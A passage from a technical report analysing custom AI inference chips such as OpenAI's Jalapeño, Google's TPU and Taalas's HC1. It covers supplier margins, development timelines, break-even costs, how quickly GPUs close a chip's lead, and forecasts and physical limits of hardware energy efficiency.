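This assumes that neither chip can take over the other's phase. The *SPAD* design, however, lets an operator reassign either type of chip to the other phase, at lower efficiency. OpenAI built Jalapeño to handle both phases. An operator with large, steady traffic can separate the phases more than one whose customers change every month.

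### A cheaper chip or a smaller margin

A custom chip can lower the price of a token because it uses less silicon and electricity, or because its supplier takes less profit. Patel and colleagues put Nvidia's gross margin at about 75 per cent, so a buyer pays about four times what the product costs to make. Google pays a considerably smaller margin to Broadcom, which helps design the TPU.

In this invented example, chip M costs as much to make as chip N and draws the same power. It is 10 per cent slower, but its supplier accepts a lower margin.

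| | Chip N | Chip M |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturing cost | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Supplier's gross margin | 75% | 50% |
| Price | $32,000 | $16,000 |
| Host, network and building | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Electricity, four years at 1.5 kW and 8 cents per kWh | $4,200 | $4,200 |
| Total over four years | $46,200 | $30,200 |
| Average output (tokens/s) | 5,000 | 4,500 |
| Energy per token | 0.30 J | 0.33 J |
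| Cost per million tokens | 7.3 cents | 5.3 cents |
| The same without the supplier's margin | 3.5 cents | 3.9 cents |

M's tokens cost 27 per cent less than N's, although M is the worse chip by every physical measure. If N's supplier cut the chip's price to about $19,000, which would still leave a margin of 58 per cent, N's tokens would cost the same as M's without any technical change.

Ironwood's results are similar. In the test where it produced 50 per cent more tokens per dollar than Nvidia's B200, it was only 5 per cent faster, and the rest of the advantage came from an hourly cost that was lower by a factor of 1.43. The 50 per cent figure is based on what an outside customer pays. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* estimates that an Ironwood chip costs Google itself $1.03 an hour, and at that cost the advantage over the B200 grows to 77 per cent.

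The hourly difference is partly margin and partly a saving in equipment, because Google links each TPU directly to its neighbours and so needs fewer switches than most rival systems. Public figures aren't enough to calculate the exact split.

Patel and colleagues estimated that Anthropic would pay 52 per cent less per unit of useful training computation on rented TPUs than on Nvidia's GB300. They assumed that Anthropic would reach 40 per cent of peak rate on the TPU and 30 per cent on the GPU. Their break-even TPU utilisation of 19 per cent implies a saving of about 37 per cent if both chips ran at equal utilisation. The rest of the estimated saving depends on the skill of Anthropic's engineers and on how honestly each maker states its chip's peak rate.

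Competition can also lower the price of GPUs. Patel and colleagues calculate that OpenAI had saved about 30 per cent on its Nvidia fleet before it deployed a single TPU, because Nvidia chose to invest in its large customers rather than lose them or cut its list prices. The saving did not change how much electricity OpenAI's GPUs used per token.

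## Histories of chip projects: the time from design to volume

OpenAI says it designed Jalapeño in nine months, but most of the chips are due in late 2027, nearly three and a half years after the company hired the project's first engineers. The full period matters to a buyer because GPUs keep improving and models keep changing while a company waits for its own chip.

### The stages

The durations below are rules of thumb for a large accelerator on a recent manufacturing process. Stages often overlap, and with luck a project doesn't need the revised stepping.

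| Stage | Rough duration | Common causes of delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | 3–6 months | New requests from the chip's future users |
| Logic design, verification and layout | 9–18 months | Late bugs, circuits that miss their clock speed |
| Masks, after tape-out | about 1 month | Errors in the design files |
| Wafer fabrication | 3–4 months | Queues for factory capacity |
| Packaging with HBM | 1–2 months | Shortages of memory or packaging capacity |
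| Bring-up | 2–6 months | Faults that nobody simulated, unfinished software |
| Revised stepping | 4–8 months each | Further faults |
| Qualification | 2–4 months | Early failures under heat |
| Growth to volume | 6–12 months | Low yield, missing parts, unfinished data centres |

Engineers first specify how much arithmetic, memory and bandwidth the chip will have and which number formats it will support. They then describe the logic in code and simulate it to find errors, while other engineers work out where every transistor and wire goes. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* gives one and a half to two years as the usual time to design a custom chip from scratch.

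At tape-out, the team hands the finished design to the manufacturer. A bug that may take an afternoon to fix the day before tape-out takes months to fix in a finished chip and requires new masks. Estimates for the hardwired HNLPU design imply that a full set of 5-nanometre masks costs about $30 million. Because late fixes are slow and expensive, verification often takes more work than design.

The factory builds the chip one layer at a time. Another rule of thumb is that each mask takes one to one and a half days, so the HNLPU's 70 or so masks would take 70 to 105 days. How many of the chips work depends on defects. Tom's Hardware estimated from a photograph that Jalapeño's main die measures about 840 square millimetres, close to the largest a factory can print. With one random defect per 10 square centimetres, only 43 per cent of such dies would have none. According to Shan and colleagues,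 Jalapeño can work with some of its cores or memory channels switched off, so OpenAI can use many of the dies that do have defects.

Packaging joins the die to its memory. Jalapeño's package holds the main die, a smaller die for outside connections and six stacks of HBM. If each of these eight parts had a 99 per cent chance of attaching correctly, about 8 per cent of packages would fail. Each failure can waste a working processor and working memory.

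In bring-up, engineers switch on the first chips, check them against the simulation and get real software running. If they find a serious fault, they order a revised version, called a stepping. By convention, a new letter (A0 to B0) usually means that the transistors have changed, while a new number (A0 to A1) means that only the wiring has. Wiring changes are quicker because the factory can start from part-finished wafers. Qualification then tests whether the chips will last. One standard test runs them hot for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, which adding engineers can't shorten.

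### When Jalapeño's nine months start and end

OpenAI counts nine months from "initial design to manufacturing tape-out". Shan and colleagues count about 16, from the first hiring in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025. OpenAI's nine months would start in February 2025, which leaves out roughly seven months in which, by Shan and colleagues' account, design work had already begun. In *Inside OpenAI's First Chip*, the podcaster Ben Lorica mentioned both figures, and a third he had heard, 19 months, to OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho (Lorica, 2026).

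The November tape-out date is for the complete package, including the memory and the base that connects it to the processor. A company could claim an earlier date by counting only the main die.

By late August 2026 the team had spent three months working with real chips, so the first ones must have arrived around May, six months after tape-out. In June the chips were running at their planned speed and power. A B0 stepping was in the factory by August, while OpenAI was still working on production qualification. OpenAI planned to begin deployment by the end of the year, with a limited number of systems, according to Axios. Shan and colleagues expect production to grow gradually through 2027, with most of the output at the end of that year.

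The table gives the number of months from each starting point to each end point, with "the end of the year" counted as December.

| | Tape-out (November 2025) | First chips in the lab (about May 2026) | First deployment (planned for December 2026) | Most output (expected December 2027) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From first hiring (about July 2024) | 16 | 22 | 29 | 41 |
| From initial design (about February 2025) | 9 | 15 | 22 | 34 |
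| From tape-out (November 2025) | – | 6 | 13 | 25 |

Much of the coverage confused these end points. The summary of OpenAI's announcement says "from design to production in nine months", although the text below it says tape-out. The website Live in the Future said the nine months ran from a blank schematic to working engineering samples, but that took about 15 months. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* is more careful, and points out that validation, yield, system integration and software all remained after tape-out.

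Jalapeño's speed relative to the usual 18 to 24 months to tape-out also depends on the starting point. It reached tape-out nine to fifteen months sooner if measured from initial design, but only two to eight months sooner if measured from first hiring. The usual range is given without defining when design starts, so comparisons like "twice as fast" depend on a guess about the starting point.

The gap between first deployment and volume is also large. Broadcom's chief executive spoke of gigawatt-scale data centres beginning in 2026. At 1.25 kilowatts per chip, as in Jalapeño's two-rack system, a gigawatt would power 800,000 chips, or 6,250 of those systems.

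### How other projects compare

Google's first TPU was working in data centres 15 months after the project started, according to the 2017 paper by Jouppi, Young and colleagues. Jalapeño will take about 22 months from initial design to first deployment, the nearest equivalent span, if it keeps to its schedule. OpenAI believes its cycle is the fastest ever for an advanced high-performance chip, and that may be true up to tape-out. The TPU was much easier to make because it used an established manufacturing process and ordinary memory instead of HBM.

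Nvidia's Rubin reached the same kind of tape-out in October 2025, one month before Jalapeño. It was starting to ship to customers by late August 2026, about ten months later, while Jalapeño still existed only as engineering samples. Nvidia has taken many chips from tape-out to shipping and already has suppliers, rack designs and customers in place, which probably explains much of its lead after tape-out. Shan and colleagues think OpenAI's software progressed faster than Nvidia's, although OpenAI had to write everything from scratch.

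Start-ups take longer when measured from their founding, because they first have to raise money and hire people. Etched, founded in 2022 to build chips only for transformers, showed its products in June 2026. Taalas presented the HC1 about two and a half years after it was founded.

Even well-funded chip projects that start early can be delayed or see limited use. Meta presented its first chip in May 2023. Microsoft unveiled its first accelerator, Maia 100, that November, and the successor slipped from 2025 to early 2026. Shan and colleagues say that neither company's programme has succeeded, though both started long before OpenAI's. That is harsh on Meta, which uses its chips to rank posts and advertisements, but neither company has made its own chips a main platform for large language models.

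A first chip is often not worth deploying widely. Shan and colleagues say that first-generation chips are generally uncompetitive, and Lorica, who has followed Cerebras since its early days, told Ho much the same. Jalapeño and the first TPU are exceptions. For a typical newcomer, the date that matters is when the second chip is ready. Companies shorten the wait by developing several generations at once. OpenAI, for example, had a second chip deep in development and a third taking shape before the first had entered service.

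Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it was looking to build its own chip design team. If it had hired its first engineers that month and matched Jalapeño's pace, it would reach tape-out in December 2027 and have most of its chips around the start of 2030.

### Two months for a new model

Taalas says it can complete part of the process from design to volume much faster. The Next Platform reports that a customer can go from finished weights to working cards in two months, because a new model requires changes to only two of the chip's metal layers.

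The HC1 itself seems to have taken longer. Meta released the model built into it, Llama 3.1 8B, in July 2024, 19 months before Taalas showed the chip. In *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* (Willison, 2026), the programmer Simon Willison guessed from the company's plans that building in a new model must have quite a long lead time. But Taalas was still developing its first chip during those 19 months, so they are weak evidence of how long the second model would take.

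Two months is plausible if the factory keeps wafers that are complete up to the layers that change, because making a whole wafer would take two months or more. The HC1 also has no HBM to attach, and its transistors stay the same from one model to the next, so there is less to verify. In its February 2026 announcement, Taalas said it expected to have a second model on the HC1 platform in its labs that spring. The two-month figure so far comes only from the company, and the best test of it would be a dated record of that second model's progress from weights to cards.

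The claim doesn't cover a new platform. Taalas planned to put a frontier model on its second-generation HC2, which requires a full design cycle because it has a different number format and packs weights more densely.

Whether the approach pays depends on how long customers keep a model. heise online doubts that it will scale economically if every new model needs its own chip. The Next Platform is more optimistic, arguing that major releases are becoming less frequent and that users grow attached to the models they have. Paresh Kharya of Taalas told the publication that training a model costs 100 times as much as getting a reasonable volume of customised chips for it. By that comparison, a large developer could afford the chips, but they might still cost more than GPUs, which the developer can reuse for its next model.

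AMD (2026) announced on 6 August that it had agreed to buy Taalas, and it completed the purchase on 17 November. *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026) gives the price as about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on certain conditions. AMD plans to add Taalas's technology to its accelerator roadmap and to sell systems that combine it with Instinct GPUs, but its announcement sets no date and doesn't describe the systems. These systems might use speculative decoding, with a small hardwired model drafting tokens for a large model on GPUs to check.

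### What AI shortened

OpenAI partly credits its own models for the speed of Jalapeño's development. It says they helped engineers try out more implementations, shortened the cycles of design, measurement and verification, and improved the arithmetic circuits. Shan and colleagues report measured reductions in area of 8 per cent for the vector units and 10 per cent for the matrix engine. OpenAI also said that the new blocks were faster and used less power than the first versions, but did not give the exact operating conditions.

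Making matrix engines 10 per cent smaller lets designers fit 11 per cent more of them into the same space. The effect on the whole chip is smaller. If we assume that matrix engines take up 40 per cent of the die and vector units 10 per cent, the two savings would free about 5 per cent of it.

Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations that would've taken humans* quotes OpenAI's president as saying that human designers could have found all the optimizations its models found, but that the models took weeks off the schedule. Weeks don't explain a gap of nine to fifteen months, or even most of a gap of two to eight months. Tom's Hardware also points to Broadcom's reuse of a lot of its logic from one customer's chip to the next. Shan and colleagues add a large budget, pragmatic design choices and a strong team. Nobody has designed the same chip both with and without AI,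 so AI's share of the savings is unknown.

AI also helped after tape-out. OpenAI has a simulator that predicts measured performance to within 5 per cent, so programmers can test ideas without waiting for time on a real chip. For some parts of GPT-OSS, routines written by AI ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts. Such work can shorten bring-up and the months of tuning that follow.

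AI can't do much to speed up manufacturing. Wafers still go through their layers one after another, packages still need HBM, and the life test still takes 1,000 hours. TechTime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved* describes Jalapeño going into validation and early testing after tape-out, like any other chip. By Amdahl's law, cutting the design stage from 18 months to nine would shorten the path from initial design to most output from 43 months to 34, or by about a fifth. Halving the design stage again would cut those 34 months by another 13 per cent. If AI makes chip design cheap enough for many more companies to try, the wait for factory capacity and memory could get longer.

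### Earning back the design cost

A company pays for engineers, design software and masks before it sells or uses any chips. OpenAI hasn't published this one-off design cost for Jalapeño. The website Live in the Future estimates that development cost $350 million to $600 million, but this is weak evidence. Taalas had spent only $30 million on research and development when it launched the HC1, a chip that probably consists mostly of memory, with 25 employees and an older manufacturing process.

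The number of chips needed to break even is

one-off cost ÷ (saving per chip-hour × hours of use).

Suppose a design costs $500 million and each chip saves $0.50 an hour compared with renting or buying a GPU that does the same work. Over four years at 70 per cent use, a chip works for about 24,500 hours and saves $12,250. The company needs about 41,000 chips to recover the design cost.

Each Jalapeño chip draws 1.25 kilowatts, so 41,000 of them would draw 51 megawatts, a small part of what OpenAI plans. The same design cost spread over 800,000 chips would be $625 per chip, or less than 3 cents per chip-hour. A company that needed only 5,000 chips would have to recover $100,000 of design cost on each one and would do better to buy GPUs.

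The break-even volume depends heavily on assumptions that nobody can check in advance. If a better GPU made the chips obsolete after two years instead of four, or if the saving were only $0.25 an hour, the company would need about 82,000 chips. An extra $30 million set of masks would raise break-even by only about 2,400 chips. Delay has a larger effect, raising it to about 60,000 chips if the savings arrive on average four years after the spending and the company could have earned 10 per cent a year elsewhere.

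Part of the cost of a hardwired chip recurs with every new model. If new masks and testing cost $10 million, and customers use the model for only one year at 70 per cent use, a saving of $0.50 an hour per card recovers that cost with about 3,300 cards. That is a small number for a popular model but a large one for a model with few users.

### How long a lead lasts

At its highest throughput on GPT-OSS 120B, Jalapeño outperformed Nvidia's GB200 by a factor of 1.9 per rated watt. If GPU performance per watt improved by 40 per cent a year, an illustrative rate, GPUs would close that gap in ln 1.9 ÷ ln 1.4 = 1.9 years.

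Jalapeño's schedule has 25 months between tape-out and most of its output. A design that was 1.9 times as efficient as the best GPU at tape-out would therefore be slightly behind the best GPU by the time most of the chips arrived. Designers plan for this, for example by choosing HBM4 before any accelerator on sale used it, but Nvidia and AMD could choose HBM4 too.

By the same arithmetic, a six-month delay would reduce a 1.9-fold lead to about 1.6-fold. The arithmetic also helps to decide whether to wait for a new stepping. Shan and colleagues expect B0 to deliver about 25 per cent more performance per watt than A0, which equals eight months of progress at 40 per cent a year. If B0 took more than eight months longer, OpenAI would have done better against new GPUs by shipping A0. This calculation leaves out the users OpenAI could have served in the meantime, which is a further reason to ship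 sooner.

A new generation of GPUs comes out every year or two, and better software improves existing GPUs in between. A custom chip that comes out just before a new GPU generation can lose most of its lead within months.

### Models that change during the wait

Designers also have to guess what models will look like several years later. Jalapeño's team started work in mid-2024, and most of its chips will still be new in 2028.

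When Taalas began its first design, no standard existed for very narrow number formats, so it invented a 3-bit one. The industry then settled on 4-bit floating-point formats, and the HC1 went on sale with an accuracy problem that the HC2 is meant to fix. Workloads also change. Shan and colleagues describe a shift from models that answer from memory to models that reason at length, and then to agents, each with a different balance of new input, cached input and output. A chip designed for the workloads of 2024 could have too little memory for agents in 2026.

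How badly a change in models affects a chip depends on what its designers fixed in the silicon. A new model whose dimensions fit the hardware poorly is a bigger problem for chips with very large systolic arrays. Shan and colleagues say that Etched, Google and Amazon make such chips.

OpenAI addresses this risk by making its chip programmable. The three open models that its engineers got running within two months were not in the original production plan. The most informative case was DeepSeek R1, which uses multi-head latent attention, a method that stores keys and values in compressed form. OpenAI had no routine of its own for this until it ran the benchmark, so its coding agent Codex wrote one. If AI can write such routines reliably, a company can put more unusual hardware into service without first building a compiler that handles every model well.

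The test was fairly easy, though, because all three models are transformers that spend most of their time on matrix multiplication. Newer, larger models such as Kimi K3 are harder to get running. Software also can't change how much memory a chip has or which number formats its multipliers accept. If developers moved to 2-bit weights, Jalapeño would save memory traffic, but its multipliers would work no faster than on 4-bit numbers.

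Taalas instead relies on making a new chip quickly. The Next Platform reports that changing two metal layers is enough even for an entirely different model, whereas the HNLPU's designers estimated the cost of a change only for new weights in the same architecture. In either case, the amount of SRAM would still be fixed in the transistors, so a new model whose KV cache needed twice as much memory per token would have room for only half the context.

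## Trend series and forecasts: whether a tenfold gain is plausible

The estimate of how long Jalapeño's lead would last assumed that GPUs do 40 per cent more work per watt each year. Leading chips have improved at about that rate over the long run, and seven more years at that rate would bring a tenfold gain. But much of the past improvement came from changes that designers can't repeat, such as the move from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers.

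### Epoch AI's two series

Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps data on more than 180 accelerators, mostly from the makers' datasheets. Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, found that the energy efficiency of leading GPUs and TPUs had risen by about 40 per cent a year, doubling every two years. Efficiency here means a chip's peak rate of 16-bit arithmetic on its matrix units, per watt. In 2026, Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gives roughly 40 per cent a year.

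A second series from Epoch AI measures how much performance the average dollar buys. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI divided the total peak performance of the chips sold, across 24 accelerators, by their cost in constant 2025 dollars. To compare number formats, it multiplied each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the format, so a chip that works twice as fast on numbers half as wide scores the same. The fitted growth rate is 49 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 36 to 66 per cent.

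The number of years to a tenfold gain is

ln 10 ÷ ln(1 + annual growth).

A tenfold gain takes 6.8 years at 40 per cent a year and 5.8 years at 49 per cent. The interval for the dollar series gives a range of 4.5 to 7.5 years.

The data on performance per dollar are short and uneven. Growth was only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It rose 2.5-fold from the first quarter to the last, which is about 40 per cent a year rather than 49. Epoch AI's longer comparison supports the higher figure. It estimates that the GB300 is 37 times as cost-effective as Nvidia's P100 of 2016, which is also 49 per cent a year over nine years.

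The series also mixes prices with costs. Epoch AI uses selling prices for Nvidia's chips but procurement costs for Google's and Amazon's, because those two companies mostly use their chips themselves. On this basis Google's TPU v6e offers 2.5 times the performance per dollar of a GB300, but part of that difference is Nvidia's profit. If Google's share of purchases grew, average performance per dollar would rise even if no chip improved.

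### Why peak figures and served tokens diverge

Both series use peak rates, which a chip reaches only if data always arrive on time. Operators care about tokens, and for a chip running at its rated power

tokens per joule = peak operations per joule × share of the peak reached ÷ operations per token.

The share reached depends on memory, batch size and software.

Memory has improved much more slowly than arithmetic. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, fitted growth rates to the best-performing Nvidia data-centre GPUs of each year from 2007 to 2025. The table compares their rates with Epoch AI's.

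| Measure | Growth per year | Years to a tenfold gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peak 16-bit operations per watt, leading chips (Rahman) | 40% | 6.8 |
| Peak performance per dollar, chips sold 2023–2025 (Epoch AI) | 49% | 5.8 |
| Peak 16-bit operations per watt, top Nvidia GPUs (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 55.4% | 5.2 |
| Memory bandwidth per watt, the same GPUs | 19.4% | 13 |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar, the same GPUs | 5.6% | 42 |

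The last two rows matter more than the first three to an operator who sells fast answers to few users, because bandwidth limits decoding speed in that case.

Peak efficiency is also improving more slowly at a fixed number format. The H100 of 2022 can do 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule. For the B300 of 2025, Del Sozzo and colleagues give an 8-bit rate of 4,500 trillion operations a second and a power rating of 1,100 watts. Since 16-bit arithmetic usually runs at half the 8-bit rate, the B300 can do about 2 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, an improvement of 13 per cent a year. If each chip uses its narrowest format instead (8 bits for the H100, 4 for the B300), the improvement is about 65 per cent a year, so most of Nvidia's recent progress in peak efficiency came from narrower number formats.

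Multiplying by the number of bits doesn't fully remove this effect from the dollar series, because the B300 is 3.1 times as fast in 4 bits as in 8, not twice as fast. Epoch AI's figure for the closely related GB300 appears to use the 4-bit rate. With the 8-bit rate, growth between the first and last quarters would be roughly 30 per cent a year instead of 40.

Peak figures can also understate progress. Rubin does 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as Blackwell, but it is rated at 1.3 to 1.6 times the power of a GB300, so its peak rate per watt is only about 1.2 to 1.6 times as high. In the July comparison by Ibarra and colleagues, however, it served two to four times as many tokens per megawatt at speeds up to 200 tokens a second per user, largely because its memory is faster.

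### Where Nvidia's thousandfold gain came from

Nvidia's K20X GPU of 2012 could do about 4 trillion operations a second, and the H100 about 4,000 trillion. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, split this thousandfold gain into factors in *Keynote NVIDIA Hardware for Deep Learning* (Hot Chips, 2023). His *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024) extended the account to the B200, rated at 20,000 trillion.

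| Source of the gain | K20X to H100, ten years | K20X to B200, twelve years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrower number formats | 16× | 32× |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× |
| Larger die area | – | 2× |
| Product | 1,000× | 4,800× |

The trend is known as Huang's law, after Nvidia's chief executive. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that it mixes number formats, from 16 bits down to 4, and say this gives nearly double the rate of progress they find.

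Dally puts the gain in energy efficiency at 1,250-fold, after allowing for the B200 drawing about four times as much power as the K20X. That is 81 per cent a year, twice Epoch AI's rate. Dividing out the factors for formats and sparsity leaves a gain of about 20-fold over twelve years, or 28 per cent a year.

### Which of these gains designers can repeat

Halving the width of the numbers cuts the energy of a multiplication about fourfold. In a lecture, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally counted such a gain for each step from 32 to 16 to 8 bits, and almost as much for the step from 8 to 4. The next halving would be to 2 bits, but accuracy experiments suggest that models start to fail at about 3.5 bits per weight. Rubin's 3-bit lookup tables reduce memory traffic but not arithmetic.

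Dally thinks chips could still make better use of the bits they have. One option is logarithmic numbers, which store only an exponent that can include a fraction, so multiplying two of them requires only an addition. In his 4-bit example, the worst rounding error is 9 per cent, against 13 per cent for floating point. Adding logarithmic numbers is harder, but a chip can group products whose exponents have the same fractional part, add each group, and multiply once per group at the end. The HNLPU uses a similar method for inputs that share a weight value. Logarithmic numbers could make 4-bit arithmetic more efficient or more accurate, but they won't bring another 32-fold gain.

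More complex instructions can bring almost no further gain in efficiency. At the 45-nanometre energies Dally uses, fetching and decoding an instruction and reading its inputs takes about 30 picojoules. A single 16-bit multiply-and-add takes 1.5, so the overhead was 20 times the energy of the arithmetic. Nvidia's matrix instruction of 2017 does 128 operations at once for 110 picojoules, and on current GPUs the overhead is about 11 per cent. Removing it entirely would improve efficiency by a factor of 1.11. This also limits what specialised chips can gain from simpler control, which their makers often present as an advantage over GPUs.

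Manufacturing is still improving, but slowly. Dally's threefold gain over twelve years is about 10 per cent a year, and at that rate a tenfold gain would take 25 years. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, estimates that a 3-nanometre transistor uses as much power as a 5-nanometre one and costs only 4 per cent less.

The same article calculates how much a transformer would gain from a move all the way from 12 to 3 nanometres. It assumes that arithmetic limits 64 per cent of the running time, memory bandwidth 26 per cent and fixed delays 10 per cent. Arithmetic becomes 14.5 times as fast, memory doesn't change, and the delays shrink by perhaps 2.6 times. By Amdahl's law, the program runs

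1 ÷ (0.64/14.5 + 0.26 + 0.10/2.6) = 2.9 times as fast.

From 7 to 3 nanometres, the gain is 1.45-fold. Decode with few users depends on memory even more, so it would gain less.

The speedup from sparsity has appeared mostly on datasheets. Since 2020, Nvidia's GPUs have been able to skip two of every four weights if they are zero, but Ibarra and colleagues write that nobody used this because developers would have had to prune and retrain their models. The version in Nvidia's Rubin GPUs discards attention scores while the model runs. It needs no retraining, but nobody has published its effect on accuracy. Doubling the silicon, as the B200 did, raises cost and power as well as speed, so it adds little performance per dollar or per joule.

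A rough upper estimate of the gain over the five years to 2031 is about fivefold, or 2.5-fold without sparsity. This multiplies the gains from shrinking formats from 4.5 to 3.125 bits (1.4), eliminating the instruction overhead (1.1), manufacturing improving at its current pace (1.6) and making sparsity fully usable (2). The estimate is generous because these factors apply to different parts of the energy use and so can't all be multiplied in practice. A tenfold gain therefore has to come partly from using less energy to move data.

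### The accelerator wall

Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, argue that the gains from specialisation eventually run out. They used the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs to model how much faster and more efficient a chip should become from more and better transistors alone. They then divided the improvement of real specialised chips by this expected gain. The quotient, which they call the chip specialisation return, estimates the gain due to the chip's design.

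Bitcoin mining chips are a clear example of how gains from design can shrink after the first move to specialised hardware. Between 2012 and 2016, their mining speed per square millimetre rose 510-fold. Better transistors accounted for a 307-fold gain, so design contributed a factor of only 1.7. The first mining chips had beaten CPUs by several orders of magnitude, but this was a one-off gain from changing the type of chip. Later designers had little to improve because every miner computes the same function.

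For neural networks, Fuchs and Wentzlaff studied image classifiers on FPGAs. Design improvements alone had produced up to a sixfold gain within about four years, because the field was young. They projected that performance could still rise 2.1- to 3.4-fold and energy efficiency 2.7- to 3.5-fold before progress stopped, including the gains from remaining improvements in transistors.

Those numbers don't carry over well to transformers. They come from four years of data on a different kind of chip running a different kind of model. Fuchs and Wentzlaff also assume that transistors stop improving at 5 nanometres and that the computation stays fixed. Factories have since moved to 3 nanometres. Nvidia got much of its later gain by changing the computation, since running a model in 4-bit numbers is a different and easier problem for a chip than running it in 16-bit numbers.

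The pattern of one large jump followed by slow progress has held up better. Google's TPU, for example, had a far larger lead over the GPU in its first generation than in its fourth. A chip hardwired for one model comes closest to the Bitcoin case. It gets one large gain because it no longer has to move weights from memory, and later gains depend mainly on better transistors and denser storage.

### The limits of CMOS

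CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all current chips. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* estimates the maximum number of arithmetic operations it could perform per joule. The calculation adds the energy needed to switch the transistors in a 4-bit multiplier to the energy needed to charge the short wires between them. An ideal chip might switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors per operation, at 0.1 to 0.6 volts, with 12.5 to 190 nanometres of wire per transistor. Ho and colleagues drew many random combinations from such ranges and took the geometric mean of the results, 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule.

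To compare the limit with the H100, they converted it from 4-bit to 16-bit operations by dividing by 16, assuming that energy grows with the square of the bit width. The converted limit is about 207 times the H100's efficiency. The B300 can be compared directly in 4-bit arithmetic, where it does about 1.3 × 10¹³ operations per joule, and the limit is about 370 times that.

The estimated limit of 207 times the H100 is uncertain by about a factor of five in either direction, so the range within one standard deviation is roughly 40 to 1,000 times the H100. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 3 per cent chance that the limit is less than ten times the H100. If chips improved by 40 per cent a year from 2022, they would reach the 207-fold limit by about 2038.

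A tenfold gain is therefore very unlikely to violate any law of physics. However, the estimate covers only the arithmetic units and their own wiring. It excludes fetching weights and caches from memory, which uses much of the energy per token on a real chip and is improving more slowly. For a busy server using current number formats, this report's earlier calculation gave a lower maximum gain of about ninefold.

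### Ways past the ceilings

That ninefold ceiling already assumes memory stacked on the processor, which accounts for about a factor of four. Nvidia plans to stack memory this way in Feynman, the generation after Rubin, and Ibarra and colleagues compare the approach to the stacking in AMD's MI300X. If stacked memory used as little energy as the best test connections, it would be the largest remaining source of gains for ordinary programmable chips. But the simulated *Upright DRAM on Logic* design saved only 13 per cent of system energy.

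The CMOS estimate assumes that chips move data as electric charge, so it excludes optical links. Sending a bit off a chip electrically takes 1 to 10 picojoules, so optical links could save energy when a model is spread over many chips. They can save at most the energy that the electrical links use now. In the simulated HNLPU, links take 16 per cent of the power, so even links that used no energy would make it only 1.2 times as efficient.

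Computing inside the memory, which the CMOS estimate also excludes, avoids moving the weights. The benefit would be small for a busy server with short conversations, because batching already shares each read of the weights among many requests. It could be larger for long conversations, which have large KV caches.

Hardwiring a model's weights into the chip is the most extreme form of specialisation, and Dally warned in Singapore against specialising this much. He said DeepSeek V3 used a new form of attention that a chip designed too narrowly for earlier models couldn't have run. His employer, Nvidia, sells programmable chips and so has an interest in this argument, but changes in models have hurt narrow designs before.

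### Roadmaps and earlier forecasts

The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, which the chip industry uses for planning, covers the period to 2037. Its 2022 edition, as *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* summarises it, expects the spacing of transistor gates to shrink from 48 to 38 nanometres and the supply voltage to fall from about 0.7 to 0.6 volts, with no change in wire capacitance per unit of length. The energy to charge a wire is proportional to capacitance, length and the square of the voltage. If wires shorten in step with the gates, the energy falls to

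38/48 × (0.6/0.7)² = 0.58

of its present value, a 1.7-fold gain in fifteen years. That is slower than Dally's threefold in twelve.

In *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, Epoch AI expects current trends in AI hardware and investment to continue through 2030. Four years of growth from the end of 2026 would multiply peak performance per watt by 3.8 and peak performance per dollar by 4.9, so these trends alone would not produce a tenfold gain by 2030.

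Nvidia's roadmap points to a similar number. At the pace of its last two main generations (Blackwell in 2024 and Rubin in 2026), Feynman would arrive around 2028 and its successor around 2030. If each doubled the tokens served per megawatt at ordinary speeds, as Rubin did, the 2030 chips would be about four times as efficient as Rubin and eight times as efficient as the GB300. Engineers will have to rewrite much of their software for Feynman's new design, so its early results may understate what it can do.

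In his 2024 slides, Dally forecast another tenfold gain from hardware, through better sparsity, number formats and data movement, and a 10- to 100-fold gain from more efficient models. He gave no date for these gains.

A small Nvidia test chip in the same slides shows how designers might get part of the hardware gain by lowering the voltage. At 0.46 volts, its lowest voltage, the chip does 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule on inputs that are half zeros, around six times the B200's advertised rate. But transistors switch slowly at low voltage. At its lowest clock speed, 152 MHz, the chip does only about a sixth as many operations per second per square millimetre as a B200. A full-sized version would save electricity but need about six times the silicon to match a B200's speed, and silicon usually costs far more than electricity. The test chip also has no HBM or links to other chips,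 and both would use power in a real product.

Earlier forecasts have been wrong in both directions. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* reports that industry roadmaps of the early 2000s expected leakage, the current that flows through switched-off transistors, to dominate chip power by the end of the decade. A new transistor shape cut leakage by orders of magnitude, and a 2014 study found that leakage used less than 2 per cent of a processor's energy. The assumption that the 5-nanometre process would be the last was also too pessimistic.

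Simple extrapolation has been too optimistic. The energy efficiency of computers doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000, so a forecaster extending this trend in 2000 would have predicted a tenfold gain in five years. It took nine years because the doubling time after 2000 was 2.7 years.

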